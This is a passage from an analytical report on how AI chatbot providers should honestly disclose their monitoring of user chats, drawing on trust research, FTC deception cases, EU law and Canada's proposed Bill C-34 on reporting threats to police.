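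Disclosing how an advertisement used personal data made it less effective when people rejected that use. Disclosure made it more effective when people found the use acceptable and trusted the platform.

By analogy with advertising, chatbot users would probably object least to software that checks for malware requests within the current conversation. They would probably object more if the provider combined months of chats to infer that someone may be violent, or passed a conversation to the police or a parent. No study has tested this ranking with chatbot users. Some of them might well prefer a referral to the police if it prevented a murder, a benefit that advertising doesn't offer.

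Brough and colleagues (2022), in *The Bulletproof Glass Effect*, found that formal privacy notices lowered trust and interest in buying even when they stressed how well the company protected its customers' data. The notices work like bulletproof glass in a shop, which protects customers but also suggests that somebody might shoot. Most of the managers the researchers surveyed had expected a privacy notice to make customers feel more secure.

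The drop disappeared when the notice also showed that the company cared about its customers, so wording can repair this kind of damage. Wording can't do much when people understand the practice and dislike it, as in the study by Kim and colleagues. Leaving the information out is also risky, because Brough and colleagues found that people were less interested in buying when privacy information was conspicuously absent.

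Friendly wording may help less in a monitoring notice than in the privacy notices these experiments tested. A monitoring notice tells customers how the company checks them, rather than mostly describing limits on what the company may do.

Openness about monitoring should raise trust among people who had imagined something worse, such as staff reading every chat, but it could also reassure fraudsters.

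## What does honesty require of a description of monitoring?

A provider that learns which facts about its monitoring worry people may prefer to leave those facts out of its notice. No notice can include everything, so an omission is dishonest only if it leaves an ordinary reader with a false belief about something that would affect what she does. By this standard, a threatening notice that exaggerates the monitoring is as dishonest as a soothing one that plays it down.

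US law on deception uses much the same standard. EU law also lists facts that companies must disclose, although parts of it may not cover chatbots. Canada is considering a bill that would require AI companies to publish their criteria for calling the police, but would not require them to call.

### Misleading people without lying

Suppose a provider's software checks every chat, its staff read the flagged ones, and the provider sometimes closes accounts or reports people to the police. The statement "We don't monitor chats" would be false. "Other users can't see your chats, and we never sell them" might be true, but it would mislead a reader who wanted to know who can see her chats, because she would probably conclude that nobody can.

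The provider could also describe its software and staff accurately but never mention the police. This would be a material omission, because someone who knew about the police might write something different. The provider doesn't have to give every fact equal prominence, though. If it begins with the harm it wants to prevent and mentions the police two sentences later, its emphasis is selective, but a reader who gets that far still has the facts right.

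The philosopher Jennifer Saul argues in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012) that misleading is no less bad than lying, contrary to what many people think. Roughly, a person lies if she says something she believes is false while vouching for its truth, but she can mislead someone by saying only true things. In one of Saul's examples, a man wants to kill a guest who has a severe peanut allergy, so he cooks with peanut oil. When the guest asks whether he put any peanuts in the meal, the man truthfully says no. Saul thinks it would be absurd to give him any credit for avoiding a lie.

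She allows exceptions for settings such as courtrooms, where each side knows it must examine the other's exact words. A bank's lawyer negotiating a data contract is in a similar position, but someone asking a chatbot about their depression isn't. A provider therefore can't defend a public notice just by showing that each sentence is true. Even a product name can mislead, as California's regulator found with Tesla's "Autopilot".

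### Would the framing work if people knew its purpose?

A notice can also influence people unfairly without giving them any false beliefs. In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. They contrast it with persuasion, which offers reasons a person can assess, and with coercion, which openly restricts a person's options. Suppose a provider found that lonely users would agree to almost anything mid-conversation, and timed its requests for consent accordingly. It would be manipulating them even if the requests were entirely true.

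The publicity test is one way to detect this. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein borrow the philosopher John Rawls's principle that a government shouldn't adopt a policy it couldn't defend in public. A stricter version requires that a framing still work when readers know why the provider chose it. A provider could tell readers "We put the helpline first because some of you may need it urgently" and the framing would still work. "We talk about safety so that you won't think about bans" fails the test, because it would make readers think about bans.

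A framing can pass this stricter test and still be manipulative, because some influences work even on people who know about them. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told people that a chatbot was trying to change their opinion, the chatbot still had about half its usual effect. The warning that Ibrahim and colleagues tested didn't reduce a flattering chatbot's influence. A provider should therefore also ask whether readers would object once they understood what it was doing.

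### The US standard for deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the US ban on deceptive business practices, explained its test for deception in a policy statement (FTC, 1983). A claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning it is likely to affect their choices. The company's intentions aren't part of the test, so a notice can be deceptive even if nobody meant it to mislead.

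If reasonable people could understand a company's claim in two ways and one is false, the company is responsible for the false one. Accurate details further down may not make up for a false headline, because people may read only the headline. When a company aims its marketing at a particular group, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would react. It would presumably judge a companion chatbot marketed to lonely people by how lonely people would understand its promises.

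The FTC doesn't treat every omission as deceptive, even when the missing information would benefit consumers. But it presumes that an omission is material if the seller knew, or should have known, that an ordinary consumer would need the information to evaluate the product. After the angry reaction to OpenAI's August 2025 post, a chatbot company would struggle to argue that it didn't know users cared about police referrals.

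In March 2026 the FTC accused the dating app OkCupid of giving an outside company access to nearly three million users' photos, contrary to its privacy policy. The proposed settlement would bar OkCupid from misrepresenting how much personal data it collects or discloses, why it does so, or how its privacy controls work. OkCupid could therefore breach the order by giving a false reason for collecting data, even if it accurately described what it collected.

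After the case, the law firm ArentFox Schiff advised companies, in *FTC's OkCupid/Match Case Signals Return to Section 5 Deception Complaints*, to avoid phrases such as "we never" unless they are sure the statement is true and will stay true until the next policy update. Anthropic takes this kind of risk when it tells people who opt out of training that it "will not use" their chats, because its privacy policy makes an exception for flagged ones. This doesn't make the wording illegal, since the FTC would still have to consider what a reasonable user expects and whether the exception would matter to her.

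According to Privacy Security Academy's *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (2026), the FTC warned in 2024 that companies could be acting deceptively if they changed their terms quietly and retroactively to cover new AI tools. A provider might face the same objection if it quietly widened its grounds for police referral and then searched old chats for matches.

### Five sentences and how to repair them

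Suppose the imagined provider's staff also read a small sample of consumer chats to improve the product. The provider deletes its business customers' data after processing, except for apparent child sexual abuse material.

| Sentence | Problem | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| "Your chats are private." | Other users can't see them, but staff can read some | "Other users can't see your chats. Our software checks them for forbidden uses, and our staff read some of them." |
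| "No human reads your data." | False | "Our staff don't read most chats. They read those our software flags, which include harmless ones, and a small sample that helps us improve the service." |
| "Zero retention" | The provider keeps some material | "We delete prompts and answers after processing, except apparent child sexual abuse material, which we keep and report as the law requires." |
| "We monitor to keep you safe." | Omits what the monitoring can cost the reader | "We monitor to prevent harm to you and others. We may close your account if you break our rules, and tell the police if we think you may seriously hurt someone." |
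| "All activity is traced." | False | "Our software checks every chat for forbidden uses. It misses some, but we may close your account for those it finds." |

Changing the second sentence to "No human reads your chats unless our software flags them" would make it true only if staff never read chats for any other reason, such as quality checks or court orders. The word "flags" can also mislead, because users who plan nothing wrong may assume that the exception doesn't apply to them. The repaired version mentions harmless chats because 92% of flagged conversations in the earlier worked example were legitimate.

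How misleading "zero retention" is depends on the audience. A bank's lawyers will look for the definition in the contract, which they would need to do with OpenAI's offer because it makes an exception for child sexual abuse material. A person at home will probably take "zero" literally. In a case it settled in 2020, the FTC challenged a technical claim that most users couldn't check for themselves, alleging that Zoom had promised "end-to-end" encryption for video calls while providing a lower level of security.

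The statement "We monitor to keep you safe" is harder to judge because it may be sincere. A provider that interrupts a conversation about suicide to offer a helpline may well be keeping the user safe. But the same monitoring can lead to a user's arrest for threatening someone else, in which case it protects the person threatened. In the workplace studies, employees seemed to object less to monitoring for safety than to monitoring of their performance, so a provider has an incentive to mention only safety. If safety is a real purpose, the provider can state it first and still tell users what the monitoring can lead to.

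### The case for bluffing

The best argument for falsely claiming that "all activity is traced" is that it could protect privacy. Deterrence depends on what people believe about the risk of being caught. If a provider could prevent the same amount of misuse by bluffing, it would need less real monitoring, and its staff would read fewer private chats. It is also hard to see why someone planning a poisoning is entitled to know his chances of being caught. Most people would lie to a murderer who asked where his victim was hiding, and few are outraged when a shop puts up a dummy camera.

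But the lie to the murderer deceives only the murderer, whereas a provider's notice goes to everyone. If 100 in a million conversations are misuse, a provider that lied in its notice would deceive people in about 10,000 legitimate conversations for each case of misuse.

Bluffing about monitoring avoids less of the harm of surveillance than it appears to, because much of that harm comes from people believing they are watched. A woman who is afraid to ask about her miscarriage goes without an answer whether or not anyone is watching. A dummy camera does less damage because honest shoppers know what counts as theft and can avoid it without giving anything up. A chatbot user often can't tell which questions about drugs or computer security are forbidden, so she may avoid the whole subject. After Pornhub's warnings, some people called a helpline in a panic because they thought they were on a watch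 list. A false claim of tracing would give more people that fear for no reason.

Exaggerated claims about monitoring can also lead people to rely on protection they don't have. State AG Report describes a settlement over NGL, an anonymous messaging app marketed to children and teenagers. The FTC alleged, among other things, that the company had made false claims about its AI content moderation. A parent who believed such claims might let a child use the app. Similarly, someone who feared a violent former partner might assume that an AI company would notice the partner's plans and warn the police.

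US regulators have also acted against companies that pretended to monitor people. Cox Media Group and two smaller firms told business customers that they could target advertisements by listening to conversations through smart devices. According to the FTC, the firms were reselling email lists. MLex's *US FTC finalizes orders with Cox, two other firms* (2026) reports that the FTC finalised the orders, worth $930,000 in total, in August.

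Falsely telling users that they are being monitored, in order to deter misuse, would fit the FTC's test for deception quite well. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and the provider would be making this one specifically to change what people do. The FTC's case isn't a direct precedent, though, because it concerned businesses that paid for surveillance they didn't get, rather than users frightened by surveillance that doesn't exist.

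A bluff also fails the publicity test, since it stops working once people know about it. An honest provider can still deter misuse by emphasizing real penalties and declining to estimate how often it catches people.

### What EU law requires companies to disclose

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company that collects personal data from someone to tell them the purposes and legal basis, who will receive the data or what kinds of recipient will, and how long it will keep the data or how it will decide that. A provider that checks chats for misuse and also uses flagged ones to train its classifiers has two purposes to disclose. Describing both only as "safety" probably wouldn't make the training clear.

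The GDPR's definition of a recipient excludes public authorities that receive data in a particular inquiry under EU or national law, so a company that only answers official demands may not have to list the police among the recipients it discloses. A company that contacts the police on its own initiative has a weaker claim to this exception, and it would still have to disclose the purpose.

The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company that makes such decisions must explain the logic involved and the likely consequences, and usually has to let the person ask for human intervention. Losing a free account used for recipes may not be significant enough to count, but losing one that holds months of work might be.

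Having an employee approve each decision doesn't necessarily exempt a company from these rules. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score was an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on it. By the same reasoning, if a reviewer nearly always accepts a classifier's result, a court might decide that the classifier made the decision. This matters for Anthropic because it says it makes no significant decisions by automated processing alone, yet it bans about 63,000 accounts a day.

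The Digital Services Act requires online intermediaries to explain in plain language in their terms how they restrict what users provide, including their use of algorithms and human review. Services that host users' content must also give a statement of reasons when they remove content or suspend an account for breaking their rules. The statement must cover the facts, the rule, whether software was involved, and how to appeal. OpenAI promises less on its help page, which says only that the company "may" give details and reasons.

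The Act doesn't have a separate category for chatbots, so the duty to give reasons depends on whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service, which stores information that users provide, at their request. A provider keeps a user's prompts so she can return to them, which looks like hosting. But the provider's own model produces the answers, and legislators were mainly concerned with content that users share. The argument for hosting is stronger when users publish a conversation through a link. OpenAI publishes a transparency report under the Act, which suggests it accepts that the Act covers at least part of its service.

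### What a provider may keep to itself

A provider can honestly refuse to publish the score at which a classifier flags a chat, the signals the classifier relies on and the kinds of misuse it tends to miss. It can even tell users why: "We don't publish these details because people could use them to avoid detection." This passes the publicity test, since the secrecy works just as well when everyone knows the reason for it. Users who read the statement know that some details are withheld, and they can decide to be cautious or use another service.

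If the provider denies that it monitors chats, she can't make that choice, because she has no reason to think she has one. She has a false belief about who might read her words, and the provider benefits from the denial only while she believes it. Anthropic's hidden Fable 5 safeguard fell between these cases, because the company disclosed that it existed but not when it acted.

European law also recognises this distinction. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that people subject to automated decisions are entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The company that made the decision doesn't have to disclose its algorithm. If it says that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. By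 analogy, a provider could tell a banned user that it had relied on three requests for help with phishing emails without revealing their scores.

A provider may sometimes have good reason not to tell a user right away that it has reported her. If it has told the police that she seems to be planning a shooting, telling her immediately could make her act sooner. The provider can keep the report secret for a time without deceiving her about its practice, provided that it clearly discloses in its public notice that it makes such reports. But it shouldn't deny the report if she asks about it directly.

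The criteria for calling the police are a separate matter from the score that triggers a flag. People need to know roughly what kind of statement could get them reported to the police, especially if they write crime fiction or talk about their anger in a chat. Published criteria could also help a would-be attacker avoid being reported, most of all if a report depends on one detail he could leave out, such as a named target. OpenAI's newer criteria can be met even if a user never mentions the target, means or timing, so publishing them would help him less.

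### Should companies have to call the police?

After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for national rules on when AI companies should contact the police. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the law professor Michael Geist argues that Canada should first make companies publish their standards for escalating a case and report each year how often they disclose users to the authorities. He points out that the responsible minister had to summon OpenAI executives to find out what the company's policies were.

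Geist fears that a low threshold for reporting would expose innocent people to police investigations and encourage companies to watch their users more closely. The reporting duty could presumably extend to emails, text messages and stored documents, since technology companies handle those too. But he accepts that the government could develop uniform standards if the published ones proved too strict.

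Supporters of wider reporting can reply that publishing a bad policy doesn't save anyone. An AI company may be the only one to have seen signs of an attack, and if reporting is voluntary, two companies can treat the same message differently. Supporters can also cite a precedent from medicine, the 1976 *Tarasoff* case, in which California's Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who has reason to think a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. However, unlike a therapist, who knows the patient, a reviewer may know only what an anonymous user has typed.

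The EU's Digital Services Act already requires a hosting service to inform the authorities promptly if it learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. If chatbots count as hosting services, their providers must report such cases in the EU regardless of their own policies. Victims are also trying to establish such a duty through the courts. NetNewsLedger's *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* (2026) mentions a California lawsuit alleging that OpenAI should have alerted police to warning signs in a user's chats.

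The disagreement depends partly on numbers that outsiders don't have. Suppose reviewers see 10,000 violent chats a year, and ten of the writers will go on to attack someone. A strict standard might lead to 100 police reports that include four of the attackers. A looser one might lead to 2,000 reports that include nine. The looser standard would identify five more attackers but send the police to 1,895 more people who weren't going to hurt anyone. Some people would think that worthwhile, but they would need to know whether the real figures were anything like these.

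Canada's Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, mostly follows the approach Geist wanted. Geist (2026), in *Everything All At Once*, explains that a regulated service would have to publish a digital safety plan stating its criteria, "if any", for notifying the police of a risk of death or serious injury, along with the number of notifications and their circumstances. A later review would consider whether to make notification compulsory. Geist doesn't mention a requirement to publish what the police found, and without those findings readers couldn't tell how many notifications were mistaken.

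The bill would also require a chatbot to stop at once if a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available. The user would then know that the system had reacted, but not whether anyone had told the police.

DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) says the published plans must leave out personal information and anything prejudicial to criminal investigations. The clause reproduced in Freezenet's *An Analysis of Bill C-34* is narrower. Apart from personal information, it excludes only what a separate law on reporting child sexual abuse material already forbids companies to disclose. A company that wanted to keep its criteria for reporting threats secret would probably need a different justification.

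In practice, the bill might still lead companies to report more people. The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* says a new regulator would issue guidelines on when services should notify the police. An Epoch Times opinion article argues that the bill's unclear duties, and its penalties of up to 3% of global revenue, would push AI companies to monitor and disclose more. The bill doesn't make failing to notify the police an offence, but a cautious company might follow the regulator's guidelines as if it did.

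British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but told reporters it fell short of what the province had wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). The bill isn't yet law. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on 5 December that a parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and would consider amendments in the new year.
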